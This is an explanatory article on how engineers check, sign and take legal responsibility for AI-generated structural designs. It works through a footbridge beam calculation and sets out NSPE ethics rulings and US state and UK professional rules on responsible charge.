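# Human expert review of AI-generated engineering designs: technical checking, senior sign-off and professional liability

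## How an engineering design is calculated, checked and signed

An engineering design is the set of calculations, drawings and specifications from which a contractor builds something. Bridges and buildings are usually one-offs with no prototype, so engineers have to show by calculation that the structure will stand before construction starts. They check the design against a design code, a published standard that sets the loads and formulas to use and the limits the design must meet. The Eurocodes are the main design codes for structures in Europe.

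Mistakes in a design can end up in what gets built, so more than one person normally looks at it. A checker, who is an engineer who did not produce the design, tests the calculations. A senior engineer with a licence or a professional charter then signs for the result. AI systems can now write the calculations, and some can build and run the computer model behind them. How useful the check and the signature are in that case depends on what the two engineers actually look at. Following one small job makes this easier to see.

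### From brief to approval

Suppose a road authority in England wants a short steel footbridge over a drainage channel beside a trunk road. This example follows the procedure in National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), the standard for motorways and trunk roads. A newer version has since replaced the February 2025 one used here.

The brief gives the span, the width and the expected use. Before doing any detailed calculation, the designer, in this procedure an organisation rather than a person, responds with a proposal in a document called an "approval in principle". It records the codes, the type of structure and the methods of analysis that the designer intends to use. The checker has to agree to it, and then the technical approval authority, which acts for the road's owner, signs it. Very minor structures do not need this document. For other structures, the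 approval becomes invalid if the design later departs from what the parties agreed, and the designer has to submit the document again if work on site has not started after three years.

The designer then calculates the forces in each member and compares them with what the member can resist. The load effect divided by the resistance is the utilisation, and a member with a utilisation above 1.0 does not meet the code. For complicated structures, the designer uses finite-element analysis, a computer method that divides the structure into small pieces to calculate forces and movements. The designer has to make sure that every program used suits the job and gives accurate answers.

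In the UK, a check category from 0 to 3 sets how independent the checker must be, so the checker may be a colleague or a separate company. Under the National Highways procedure, the checker builds separate analytical models, and the designer and checker may not swap calculation sheets. They may talk to make sure their results are comparable, and they need not use the same method. The checker also confirms that the calculated figures appear correctly on the drawings.

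By signing off a design, a licensed or chartered engineer accepts responsibility for it. For the footbridge, the designer and checker each sign a certificate that the work is complete and that they have exercised "due professional skill and care". In North America, the engineer of record, who answers for the project's design, seals the documents. O'Beirne (2025) writes in *Seals and Signatures Evidence of Responsible Charge by Design Professionals Part 4* that construction drawings almost always carry a seal and signature on each sheet, while sealed calculations typically carry them on the first page. The seal identifies the person in responsible charge, who has the degree of control over the work that licensing law requires, and so "the licensee possessing the risk". Calculations are now kept in spreadsheets and software files that anyone with access can alter, so O'Beirne considers it safer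 to seal a PDF copy and let that copy take precedence.

The approving authority acts last and appraises only criteria and methods. It does not ask for the calculations and will not review them if the designer sends them. This division of work dates from the early 1970s, when structures failed during erection at Yarra in Australia, Milford Haven in Wales, Koblenz in Germany and over the Danube in Austria. After the Merrison Report on those failures, the British ministry limited itself to examining criteria and methods and began to require a certificate of independent check. When the authority accepts that certificate, the designer and checker keep all their responsibilities, and National Highways expressly leaves them responsible for the "arithmetical correctness of the calculations". Local authorities use similar forms. On Bristol City Council's *Design and Check Certificate*, a consultant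 signs the comments, and the council's structures manager then agrees the criteria and accepts the certificate subject to those comments.

### Three questions about one beam

A reviewer can check the arithmetic in a calculation from the calculation sheet alone. To check whether the designer applied the design code correctly, the reviewer also needs the code. To check whether the model describes the real structure, the reviewer needs the drawings, some knowledge of the site, and an idea of how the contractor will build it.

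The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), the UK professional body, divides the work in much the same way. The designer first checks their own package, and a technical manager reviews it. The checking engineer then confirms on IStructE's *Calculation model design and check certificate* that the data are accurate, complete and appropriate, that the methods are suitable and correctly applied, and that the results are consistent with the inputs and with expectations.

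One of the footbridge's main beams spans 8 m. It carries a permanent load of 6 kN/m, mostly its own weight and the deck's, and a variable load of 5 kN/m from people. The Eurocodes have the designer multiply permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads by 1.5, so the design load is

1.35 × 6 + 1.5 × 5 = 15.6 kN/m.

For a beam that rests on a support at each end, the largest bending moment is at mid-span and equals wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L the span:

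15.6 × 8² / 8 = 124.8 kNm.

The resistance is calculated using Eurocode 3, the steel code. SteelConstruction.info's *Member design* sets out the rules of the code's first generation, which stays in force until March 2028. For ordinary compact steel sections, the bending resistance is the plastic section modulus (a measure of the shape's capacity to resist bending) times the yield strength of the steel, divided by a safety factor that the UK sets at 1.00. A beam with a modulus of 622 cm³ in steel that yields at 275 N/mm² has a resistance of 171 kNm. The utilisation is 124.8 / 171 = 0.73, so the beam passes with about a quarter of its strength to spare.

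Suppose an AI system did this calculation and assumed that the deck restrains the beam sideways along its whole length, when in fact the deck panels sit loose on the beams and provide no restraint. When a beam bends under load, its top flange is in compression, and a long slender flange can buckle sideways and twist the beam. Engineers call this lateral-torsional buckling. A beam with enough restraint to its compression flange does not buckle this way, so under its assumption the AI had no reason to check for it. Without the restraint, the designer must multiply the resistance by a reduction factor. With an illustrative factor of 0.45, the resistance drops to 77 kNm and the utilisation is 124.8 / 77 = 1.62.

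The beam fails because the AI based its calculation on the wrong beam. Its arithmetic was correct, and it used the right clause of the code for the beam it assumed.

A factor of 0.45 is not unusual. *Steel Buildings in Europe*, a design guide from the Belgian steel-industry body Infosteel, contains a worked example of a 5.7 m beam restrained sideways only at its supports. The first sheet checks the cross-section and finds a moment of 90.48 kNm against a resistance of 189.01 kNm, a ratio of 0.479, marked "OK". That check alone would suggest that the beam is less than half used. The next sheet calculates the critical moment at which an ideal beam of this shape would buckle, 113.9 kNm, and from that a reduction factor of 0.480. Multiplying the cross-section's resistance by that factor leaves about 91 kNm, almost exactly the applied moment.

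Even that step depends on modelling choices. The example places the load on top of the beam, 165 mm above the middle of the section, where it helps push the beam over. According to SteelConstruction.info, Eurocode 3 has no expression for the critical moment, so engineers take it from a supplementary document or a separate program.

Code errors and model errors can be harder to tell apart than the footbridge example suggests. If the AI's sheet had listed the beam as unrestrained and then left out the buckling check, that would have been a misuse of the code, and a checker with the code open would find it. Because the sheet listed the beam as restrained, the page itself shows no error. If the sheet had not stated whether the beam was restrained, a reviewer could not tell which kind of error it was. This is a good reason to make designers, human or AI, write down their assumptions.

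Human engineers make the same mistake. CROSS (2025), a scheme through which engineers report safety concerns in confidence, published a case about overestimated restraints against lateral-torsional buckling, which affected the load capacity of a new temporary structure that another firm had designed. *Digital reflections* (Lockhart, 2026) describes an IStructE review of over 900 CROSS reports, of which 43% involved digital processes and 22% involved calculation errors, often linked to inconsistent calculations and to assumptions. Engineers choose what to report, so these percentages are not failure rates. They still fit the argument IStructE makes when presenting Lockhart's guide to engineering calculations, *Calculation models* (2026), that failures often begin with a reasonable assumption that nobody examined, such as a boundary condition (how a structure is held at its edges).

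### What the checker and the signing engineer can each catch

The technical checker has the time and the remit to check every line, and should catch a multiplication error, a factor of 1.35 where 1.5 belongs or a missing clause. Finding the loose deck depends on where the checker starts. A checker who builds a new model from the drawings has to decide what holds the top flange, and will probably notice that nothing does. If the checker instead starts from the AI's sheet, they accept its assumed restraint along with its loads, recalculate everything and confirm 0.73.

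That second outcome is a common-cause error, one mistake that misleads both designer and checker because they share its source. The ban on swapping calculation sheets only partly guards against it, because the shared source can also be a tool. In April 2026 CROSS published a report about an analysis program whose database held wrong data for a steel section. Two engineers who used that program would get the same wrong answer even if they never exchanged a sheet. The National Highways procedure makes both the designer and the checker responsible for the programs used, but that helps only if somebody tests them.

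The signing engineer seldom has time to repeat the calculation, but can bring a sense of how structures behave and how contractors build them. Someone who has seen many bridges may look at a drawing of an 8 m beam with a slender top flange and ask within a minute what stops the flange from buckling sideways. The same person will not find a wrong digit on page 40 of the load tables. Checking and signing therefore catch different errors, and an error can pass both stages if the checker assumes the concept is settled because a senior engineer will sign for it, while the senior engineer assumes the model is sound because the checker has ticked every line.

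Simple independent estimates narrow the gap. Engineering New Zealand's *Are you too reliant on computer modelling* uses a near-failure to argue that engineers should check all computer output with simplified hand calculations and load diagrams. For the footbridge, such a check would confirm the moment of 124.8 kNm in a couple of lines, but it would expose the missing restraint only if the engineer sketched how the deck sits on the beams.

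IStructE says on its page *Technology and digital* that producing calculations used to be the slowest part of design, which gave designers time to think and rethink the basis of their model. Computers took much of that time away. An AI system that returns the beam calculation in seconds presumably takes most of the rest, so if the thinking happens at all, it has to happen during review.

### If the beam falls

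Three kinds of legal liability could follow. A professional is liable for negligence if they fail to meet the standard of care, which is the skill and diligence the law expects of a reasonably competent professional, and the failure harms someone they had a duty to protect. Contractual liability arises from breaking a promise in a contract, which may be to take care or to achieve a particular result. Strict liability applies to harm, typically from a defective product, without proof of fault.

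The certificate that the designer and checker signed for the footbridge refers to "due professional skill and care", a phrase from the law of negligence. A designer who promised only that can argue that a competent engineer might have made the same mistake about the deck. That argument would not help a designer who promised in the contract that the bridge would carry its load.

### Where AI enters the work

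In drafting, AI systems write reports and produce building models. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) cites several earlier projects in which agents generated and reviewed building models in the modelling program Revit. Agents are AI systems that plan a series of steps and operate other software. Firms also develop their own tools. IStructE's examples are tools that find codes and standards, help generate finite-element models or help create calculation documents.

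An engineer doing a calculation may ask a language model, an AI system trained on text, for the right formula and clause. The note on language models that accompanies IStructE's *Calculation models* recommends that engineers ask about one aspect at a time, such as the bending resistance of a beam, and request references and definitions of every quantity. The model can also write the spreadsheet formulas or a short program to do the sums.

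Agents that run analysis software also build the model. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models*, gave their agents written descriptions of 20 flat frames and had them produce input files for three common analysis programs, with ten runs for each frame. The SAP2000 files were correct in every run. Two frames in ETABS and five in OpenSees were correct in nine of ten runs. In SAP2000 and ETABS, the two commercial programs, an engineer can open the finished model and inspect its supports and loads before running the analysis.

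Three-dimensional frames are harder because every beam, slab and column has to connect to its neighbours both within a floor and between floors. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on ten irregular frames. A run counted as accurate only if every monitored structural response came within 1% of a hand-built model. Accuracy averaged 90%, with runs taking under three minutes and costing under $0.20 each. Both systems ran on fairly small models, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

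A wrong answer in one run in ten gives a checker plenty of work, but the scoring also does not test for the kind of error that brought down the footbridge. In both experiments the researchers described the supports, loads and material behaviour, and an agent succeeded if it built what they described. There was no real building to compare with the description. An agent told that the deck holds the 8 m beam sideways could pass this kind of test every time, even if the deck did not hold it.

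## An ethics ruling on AI-drafted plans, and what licensing boards require of the signer

An engineer who seals the footbridge design is responsible for the loose deck, even if an AI system made the wrong assumption about it. It is less clear what the engineer has to do first to be entitled to seal it. In the United States, each state has a licensing board that applies state law and can take a licence away. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is a membership society without that power. Its Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on hypothetical cases under the society's code of ethics. One of these opinions concerns an engineer who let AI draft a set of plans.

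### Case 24-2

NSPE published the opinion, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2), with four others in September 2025, according to its *PE Matters* (2025).

In the case, Engineer A is a licensed environmental engineer with several years of experience. A client wants a report on an organic compound that is emerging as a contaminant, and plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site. The report has to analyse monitoring data from the same site, which Engineer A has observed for over a year. Engineer A is technically strong but less confident as a writer, and has always relied on draft reviews from a mentor, Engineer B, who has just retired.

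Engineer A feeds the client's information into an AI system and refines the output with a few prompts to get a draft report. Engineer A checks it thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and running phrases through a search engine to make sure the text is not copied. After rewording a few passages, Engineer A marks the report as a draft, seals it and sends it without mentioning AI. For the plans, Engineer A uses an AI drafting tool that is new to the market and that they have never used. Engineer A gives the plans only a cursory review, adjusts some elements to suit the site and again does not mention AI.

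The client is satisfied with the report, although it reads as if two people wrote it. The introduction is remarkably polished, while the section on the monitoring data needs small edits. The plans, however, have dimensions that do not line up and lack safety features that local regulations require, so the client tells Engineer A to revise them.

Nobody in this case did the checker's job. Engineer B used to do something like it, but after Engineer B retired, the client was the first person to examine the plans closely. Many clients would not have noticed the missing safety features.

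One of the three questions the board answered was whether using AI for the report was ethical, given that Engineer A had checked it thoroughly. The board found it partly ethical. Engineer A knew the subject and verified the content, so the board considered the report to be under Engineer A's direction and control. But Engineer A had shared the client's information without permission, and the report did not cite the technical sources it should have.

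The board was also asked about the plans, which had received only a high-level review. It did not object to AI drafting tools as such, but it found it unethical that Engineer A failed to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the document. (The facts mention a seal only on the report, but the board answered as if the plans had one too.) The board also said that Engineer A did not have to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it.

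The board bases much of its reasoning about the plans on a comparison with an intern. An engineer who gives an intern a problem sets guidelines and constraints, challenges the intern's answer, and accepts it only after understanding it. The board expects engineers to do the same with AI, and wants them to scrutinize AI-generated technical work at least as closely as human work.

The comparison is useful, but an AI tool can be harder to supervise than an intern. A supervisor learns over months which mistakes to look for in an intern's work, but Engineer A was using the drafting tool for the first time. An intern also works slowly enough for the supervisor to check the plans partway through, whereas an AI tool may finish the whole set before anyone thinks to check.

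The board relied on two of its earlier opinions. In Case 90-6 (1990), it found that engineers could ethically seal drawings made with computer-aided drafting and design, whether they had made the drawings themselves or directed others who did. The board already named AI as the next step, and worried that engineers would use such systems as "a crutch or substitute for judgement".

In Case 98-3, an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting engineers design and price any construction project by pointing and clicking, even a highway if they had no experience of highways. The engineer then began to offer facilities design, a field in which they had never worked, and the board called this unethical. The board noted that Engineer A, by contrast, was competent to do the work. Engineer A could have spotted a missing safety feature but did not look closely enough to find one.

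### Can a final signature ever be enough?

Under NSPE Position Statement 10-1778, an engineer in responsible charge must be "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion", and must either make the engineering decisions or have direction and control over those who do. An engineer who reviews documents after they are prepared, "without involvement in the design and development process", is not in responsible charge.

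Suppose an AI agent receives the brief for the footbridge and returns complete calculations and drawings within an hour. An engineer then spends a week on them, builds a separate model, finds the loose deck, corrects the beam and seals the package. Correcting the beam was design work, but the engineer only reviewed the rest after the agent had finished it. Under NSPE's wording, that is not responsible charge, however good the review was. A colleague who chose the type of beam at the start and then glanced at the output might have a better claim to responsible charge.

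There is a reason for this rule, even though it seems perverse. The assumption that ruined the footbridge design was made at the start, and nothing on the sheet looked wrong afterwards. An engineer who had decided how the deck would be attached would have known that it was not fixed. A reviewer who comes in at the end has to reconstruct each early decision from the output, including those the output does not mention.

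In Case 24-2 the board did not apply its own definition very strictly. It accepted that the report was under Engineer A's direction and control because Engineer A reviewed it after the AI had drafted it. Engineer A's other involvement does not explain why the board accepted the report but not the plans. For the report, Engineer A had watched the site for a year, gathered the information and steered the prompts, but Engineer A had also supplied the information for the plans and adjusted them to the site. The difference was how thoroughly Engineer A checked each document. The board quoted the definition against the plans but mostly criticised the lack of scrutiny, so it remains unclear whether a thorough late review would have made them acceptable.

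Another opinion by NSPE's board, on sealing another party's design, is stricter. A public agency chose the repair method for each segment of its underground utility lines and hired a consulting firm to draw the plans. The agency then wanted the firm's engineer to seal them. The engineer was qualified to design such repairs and had reviewed the drawings, but the firm had made none of the engineering decisions and never received the data it had requested on the condition of the lines. The board found that sealing the drawings would be unethical, and possibly "plan-stamping", the trade's name for selling a seal on someone else's work. An engineer who receives a finished design from an AI agent, without the reasons for its choices, is in much the same position.

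The same opinion describes how the board relaxed an earlier standard. In Case 86-02, a chief engineer sealed plans by staff he trusted, because the firm had too many projects for him to review every design in detail. The board decided in 1986 that he could not ethically seal plans that he had neither prepared nor checked in detail. Many engineers objected that this was how firms normally worked. In Case 90-6 the board relented, and since then it has been enough to direct the work and to check and review the plans "in some detail". The board explained that the code must reflect prevailing practice and not impose an impossible standard. If most firms come to have agents produce whole designs, the board will again hear the argument that its standard should reflect normal practice, and its own precedent supports that argument.

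A signature on a design that no engineer steered does not meet the current definition. The definition still leaves a good deal of room for autonomous work. Before the agent starts, the engineer could decide which loads and codes apply, what restrains the beam and which types of structure to compare. The agent could then do everything between those decisions and the signature. The "approval in principle" for British road bridges is already a suitable stopping point. An agent that finishes in an hour would not pause there by itself, so the engineer would have to insist on the stop.

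### What the state rules require

NSPE's definition is not the law, and legal definitions vary. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge*, in the text current to January 2025, the engineer "makes or reviews and approves" the engineering decisions. These include which alternatives to investigate and compare, which design standards, methods and materials to use, and the decisions that go into the calculations. If someone else recommends a criterion, the engineer must determine whether it applies before using it.

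California also has a test for disputed cases. The signing engineer must be able to answer questions from licensed engineers competent in the same field, in enough detail to leave little doubt about their technical knowledge of the work. They must show that they made the decisions, or reviewed and approved them, and knew the project well enough to do so, but they don't have to defend those decisions as they would against an opponent.

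The engineer who spent a week on the agent's footbridge would probably meet California's requirements, but the timing is in doubt because the engineer has to approve decisions "prior to their implementation". If implementation means construction, a review at the end is early enough. But it could also mean carrying a decision into the next stage of design. In that case the review would be too late for the choice of beam, because the agent had already based the following forty pages on it. It would also be hard for an engineer to approve the choice of alternatives if the agent discarded most of them and kept no record.

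The Florida Board of Professional Engineers (FBPE) has a very similar definition in the July 2026 edition of its rulebook, *61G15, F.A.C* (2026). It adds that the engineer must have "personal knowledge of the technical abilities of the technical personnel doing the work". If an AI agent counts as personnel, an engineer who is using it for the first time fails that condition, as Engineer A would have. If it counts as software, a much shorter rule applies. The Florida Administrative Code's *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993) makes engineers responsible for the results of any software they use, but gives no guidance on how much to check.

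Alabama is harder on late reviewers. According to the American Bar Association's *50-State Survey of Licensed Design Professional's Stamping and Sealing Obligations* (2018), the engineer there "shall have made decisions on technical matters of policy and design". Work counts as prepared under the engineer's responsible charge only if all of the following happened and someone documented it:

- the client made the request directly to the engineer or the engineer's firm;
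- the engineer supervised the preparation and had input before completion;
- the engineer reviewed the final documents;
- the engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them.

Under these 2018 terms, the week-long review comes too late. An engineer could perhaps call the brief "input", but writing a brief is weak grounds for claiming to have made the technical decisions.

A more recent Alabama opinion concerns someone without a licence who works out loads from a building's construction documents, designs the roof or floor members, and issues drawings for buying and installing them. In *The Standard* (2026), the Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors decided that this is practising engineering without a licence. The board did not discuss AI, but a supplier whose AI system did the same work without an engineer could presumably expect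 a similar decision.

Utah's statute, reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, is the most interesting for AI because it allows review after the fact and lists whose work an engineer may review that way. Engineers may seal work that they prepared personally, or that an employee, subordinate, associate or drafter prepared under a licensee's supervision. They may also seal a design by another licensed engineer, an architect or a person exempt from licensing, if they thoroughly review all of it and correct it before submitting it.

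An AI agent is not a licensed engineer and seems unlikely to qualify as an exempt *person*. So if the agent is the author of the design, Utah's permission for late review does not cover it. If the agent is only a tool, like a spreadsheet, then the engineer "personally prepared" the footbridge design. That description fits poorly, because the engineer only wrote a paragraph and waited an hour.

In its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2024), the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors called AI software a tool like any other. Engineers may use it if they are already competent in the work, know how the software uses and stores client data, and review the outputs to make sure they are complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles. The board considered its existing rules adequate.

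Calling AI a tool is sensible when a program answers a question about one clause of a code. The label fits poorly when the program chooses the structural system, because these definitions all reserve such choices for an engineer. California's and Florida's boards could accommodate an AI agent by treating its choices as proposals for the engineer to approve, though Alabama's wording leaves less room for that.

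### North Carolina's test

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors has gone further than the other licensing boards. Until May 2024, its rules let an engineer exercise responsible charge only over an employee's work, according to Eben's *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise "Responsible charge" have changed*. The board then loosened that rule, and in July 2025 it approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*.

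Under the guidelines, an engineer who uses AI must exercise direct control, oversee the input data, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The last requirement covers any AI program, so having a second AI system confirm the first one's answer does not satisfy it. The engineer should also review the work in progress as well as the final product, give the AI only data they have verified, and keep records of inputs, outputs, methods and validation.

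An engineer with a pocket calculator and a table of steel sections can reproduce the AI's utilisation of 0.73 for the 8 m footbridge beam in a few minutes. They will get the same figure even if the deck is loose, because reproducing the output shows only that the arithmetic follows from the inputs, and here the inputs were the problem. The guidelines cover this with a separate requirement to verify the data, which does more for safety on this beam than the reproduction test.

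Now suppose the AI system designs a branching steel support for a larger bridge. It generates 5,000 shapes, runs a finite-element analysis on each, and keeps the lightest one that passes. If "the output" includes how the program arrived at the shape, no engineer can reproduce it. At two hours per shape, modelling and assessing all 5,000 would take 10,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Many such programs also use random numbers, so even rerunning the program may produce a different shape.

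The test is more reasonable if "the output" means the engineering result, which is the stresses and movements of this shape under these loads. An engineer might need a few days to build one conventional finite-element model of the final shape and check that the forces at the supports add up to the applied load. The engineer cannot confirm that no lighter shape exists, but that is a question of cost. The guidelines do not define the output, but one passage refers to "results" that the engineer can understand, replicate and, if necessary, reproduce, which fits the more lenient reading better.

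Even so, an optimised shape needs a more careful check than an ordinary one. The program solves a problem of the form

minimise W(x) subject to uᵢ(x) ≤ 1 for every check i,

where x describes the shape, W is its weight and uᵢ is the utilisation in each check that somebody gave the program. The lightest solution usually has at least one utilisation at or very near 1, since otherwise the program could normally have removed more steel. A failure mode that nobody put on the list does not constrain the shape at all.

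The footbridge beam gives an idea of the effect. The designer's section had a modulus of 622 cm³ and a utilisation of 0.73. An optimiser that took the deck for a full restraint, and could choose any size, would reduce the modulus to

124.8 kNm / 275 N/mm² = 454 cm³,

at which the utilisation is exactly 1.0. Without the restraint, and with the same illustrative reduction factor of 0.45, the utilisation rises to 1 / 0.45 = 2.22, compared with 1.62 for the original beam. (A slimmer beam would probably have an even lower factor.) The same wrong assumption does more damage, because the optimiser has removed the spare strength that might have absorbed part of it. Anyone who reproduces the result by running only the checks on the program's list will find that they all pass.

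The guidelines also do not define AI, so it is unclear which programs they apply to. Engineers used optimisation software long before language models existed. If a conventional optimiser is not an "AI program", an engineer could use it to reproduce the search itself. Some optimisers might count as AI under the Texas board's definition, which includes software capable of "learning, decision making, and problem solving".

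The word "capable" is a further weakness. The guidelines require the engineer to be able to reproduce the output, but do not clearly require them to do so for every design. This competence test resembles California's and would exclude the buyer of the CD-ROM in Case 98-3. It would not have stopped Engineer A, who could very likely have drawn the plans by hand but did not check them.

### Telling the client

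In its discussion of Case 24-2, the NSPE board wrote that AI had "fundamentally shaped" the report and the plans, and that this warranted disclosure. It cited the code's requirement that engineers give credit where it is due, and an earlier opinion, Case 83-3, on acknowledging others' significant contributions. In its conclusion, however, the board found no professional or ethical obligation to disclose, reasoning that AI resembles other design software. It then advised engineers to consider disclosing AI's involvement when it plays a significant role.

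These two passages are somewhat inconsistent. Although "warranting" can be read as a recommendation, and the board did note that no universal guideline requires disclosure, the board cites a duty in the code in its discussion and then denies in its conclusion that there is one. It seems to have treated AI as a contributor in one passage and as a program in the other. The same uncertainty makes Utah's statute awkward to apply.

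The duty to give credit is a weak basis for disclosure because it protects people whose work others might pass off as their own, and an AI system has no interest in being credited. The board's ruling on confidentiality is a better basis. An engineer may not reveal a client's information without prior consent, and asking for consent to put it into an AI system tells the client that AI is involved. On the facts of Case 24-2, Engineer A therefore had to tell the client that AI was involved.

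How far that argument applies depends on the software. The board described the AI tools as "open-sourced" and treated uploading the data as the same as putting it in the public domain. But open-source only means that the program's code is public. An engineer can run such a program on an office computer without sending the data anywhere, while a closed commercial service may store everything it receives. The Texas board's advice to find out how the software uses and stores data is more precise. If the data never leaves the office, confidentiality is no longer a reason for disclosure, though the contract or the engineer's insurer may still require it.

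The checker arguably has the greatest need to know that an AI system drafted the work. A checker who learns that one wrote the footbridge sheet has a reason to begin with the assumed restraint rather than the multiplication. NSPE's opinion doesn't address this because the case it considers has no checker.

### What the boards had changed by late 2026

The state engineering boards' common council, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), writes the licensing exams and a Model Law that states can copy. It adopted a position statement on AI at its annual meeting in August 2025, according to its *Licensure Exchange* (2025). Under the statement, licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility and must perform "independent checks to confirm accuracy and reliability" before they use an AI output. AI results should be verifiable, with documented methods, data sources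 and assumptions.

That last requirement would have helped with the footbridge. The statement does not specify how independent the check must be, or whether the engineer has to take part before the design is complete. It leaves those details to the state boards and urges them to write specific guidelines or rules.

The statement has little legal weight by itself, as Idaho's response shows. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed it on to the state's engineers in a January 2026 letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, but wrote that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. The board also mentioned a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses, and expected more guidance or regulation in the coming years.

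NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) lists 96 motions for the council's next meeting, in August 2026. None is under the heading of AI, although many entries give only the number of the clause to be amended. In one motion, set out in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), the licensing committee proposed that the Model Law define a seal as representing that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document". The motion, which the council's board of directors supported, would tie the seal more explicitly to control over the work, but the proposed definition does not specify what counts as control over an AI system's work.

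In an October column, the executive director of Florida's board, Zana Raybon, wrote that AI and remote work were changing engineering in ways the state's regulatory framework "wasn't built to handle" (FBPE, 2025). She asked, "Can an engineer truly 'review and approve' something produced by an algorithm?" The phrase "review and approve" comes from Florida's definition of responsible charge. Raybon did not answer directly, but insisted that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for the work. The board's chair that year, Ramsey (2025), invited engineers to suggest professional standards for the rules.

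A year later the board had amended many rules, but apparently none of them to address AI. FBPE's *Recent Updates to Florida Engineering Rules* (2026) lists the changes up to 5 October 2026, which cover matters such as experience, education and building inspectors. In July the board amended the rule that contains the definition of responsible charge, but in that edition the definition still has the engineer reviewing and approving proposed decisions, and it does not mention AI.

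Architects face the same question under the term "responsible control". The *National Council of Architectural Registration Boards Rules of Conduct*, as Wyoming uses them, define it as control over documents and detailed knowledge of their content "during their preparation". Like NSPE's definition, this is hard to reconcile with a review at the end. The council (NCARB), the architects' counterpart to NCEES, held a workshop on AI for 150 licensing board members in June 2024. Its directors then adopted a statement, reprinted in Building Enclosure's *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*, that acknowledges legitimate questions about how AI might alter the architect's responsibility.

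The February agenda of the California Architects Board (2026) lists three draft NCARB resolutions for 2026, on mutual recognition with the UK's architects, a restatement of existing policies, and wider access to NCARB's certificate. None is about AI in architectural practice, which the agenda lists as a separate topic for discussion. The same three resolutions were on the board's May agenda.

The professional societies have mostly restated the principle. A policy from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) holds that AI cannot replace the judgement of a licensed engineer. NSPE goes further, holding that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. That would put some of the burden on the maker of Engineer A's drafting tool, whereas the state rules described above leave all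 of it with the signing engineer.

An anonymous website, AI Home Building (2026), stated that by April 2026 no state board had disciplined a licensee for insufficient oversight of AI. This is weak evidence, because NCEES has 69 member boards and a case may not mention AI even where an engineer used it. The five enforcement cases in Alabama's newsletter for that month concern familiar matters such as a faulty land survey, unlicensed practice and undisclosed discipline in another state.

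A board could act against someone like Engineer A without a rule on AI, because sealing plans without being in responsible charge of them is already an offence. Boards have revoked licences over failures of engineering oversight before, as after the Hyatt Regency collapse. The difficulty would be proving that the signer was not in responsible charge. In North Carolina, the board could ask for the records of inputs, outputs and validation. In California, it could have other engineers question the signer about the plans, and an engineer who had only glanced at them would struggle to explain why the dimensions did not line up.

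## The UK structural engineers' rules for checking work done with language models

In the UK, IStructE's guide *Calculation models*, with its check certificate and companion note on language models, deals with the check itself, whereas the American boards concentrate on the engineer who signs and how much control they need over the work. The guide puts hand calculations, finite-element models and automated design into what IStructE calls "one clear framework". The guidance comes from a professional body, so it binds an engineer only if a contract or an employer adopts it.

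### What the certificate records

The designer's half of IStructE's certificate records the designer's self-check and the technical manager's review, which also covers a "model document". The footbridge's designer would presumably record in that document what holds the beams sideways. If so, the technical manager is the first person with a good opportunity to ask whether the deck really holds them.

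The checking engineer then signs the other half. A note on the form specifies chartered status in structural engineering, so the checker can't be a junior colleague who is good with numbers. The form also defines four depths of check:

- In a process review, the checker looks at the overall design process and confirms that the designer has done all the required analysis and calculations.
- In spot checks, the checker examines key elements for failure modes that could endanger life or cause a critical structural failure.
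- In a basic-level check, the checker reviews the design for failure modes that could lead to catastrophic collapse or significant damage.
- In a full detailed check, the checker examines every element against the codes, standards and safety factors.

A deeper check is not always more likely to catch the loose deck. A process review would probably miss it, because a beam listed as restrained needs no buckling calculation and the package looks complete. Spot checks would catch it only if the checker picked the main beam and questioned its inputs. A basic-level check is more likely to catch it than the name suggests, because the checker starts from the ways the bridge could collapse, and sideways buckling of a main beam is an obvious one. A full detailed check takes the longest, but it would still miss the problem if the checker copied the restraint from the designer's sheet.

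The form uses the same statements for all four depths of checking, so a checker who made only spot checks still certifies that the data are "accurate, complete, and appropriate" without having looked at all of them. Anyone relying on the certificate should look at the depth of checking as well as the signature.

### Who may do the check

IStructE's four depths of checking set how much the checker examines. The National Highways standard requires a comprehensive check in every category, and its categories set how independent the checker must be of the designer.

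| Category | Typical structures | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single spans under 5 m; retaining walls holding back 1.5 to 2.5 m | Another engineer, possibly from the design team |
| 1 | Single spans from 5 m to under 20 m with little skew; retaining walls from 2.5 m to under 7 m | Another engineer, possibly from the design team |
| 2 | Everything that fits no other category | A separate check team, possibly in the same organisation |
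| 3 | Complex structures, such as spans over 50 m, movable or suspension bridges and novel designs | A check team from a separate organisation |

The footbridge spans 8 m, which normally puts it in category 1, so the checker may be from the same team as the designer. The branching steel support that an AI system picked from 5,000 shapes would probably be in category 3, because the standard puts "unconventional, novel or esoteric design aspects" there.

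The approving authority considers the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and the whole-life cost, and can require a higher or lower category. A departure from the standards typically moves a simple structure up to category 2. The listed criteria don't include how the designer produced the calculations, so a footbridge designed by an AI agent gets the same category as one designed by hand unless the authority requires a different one.

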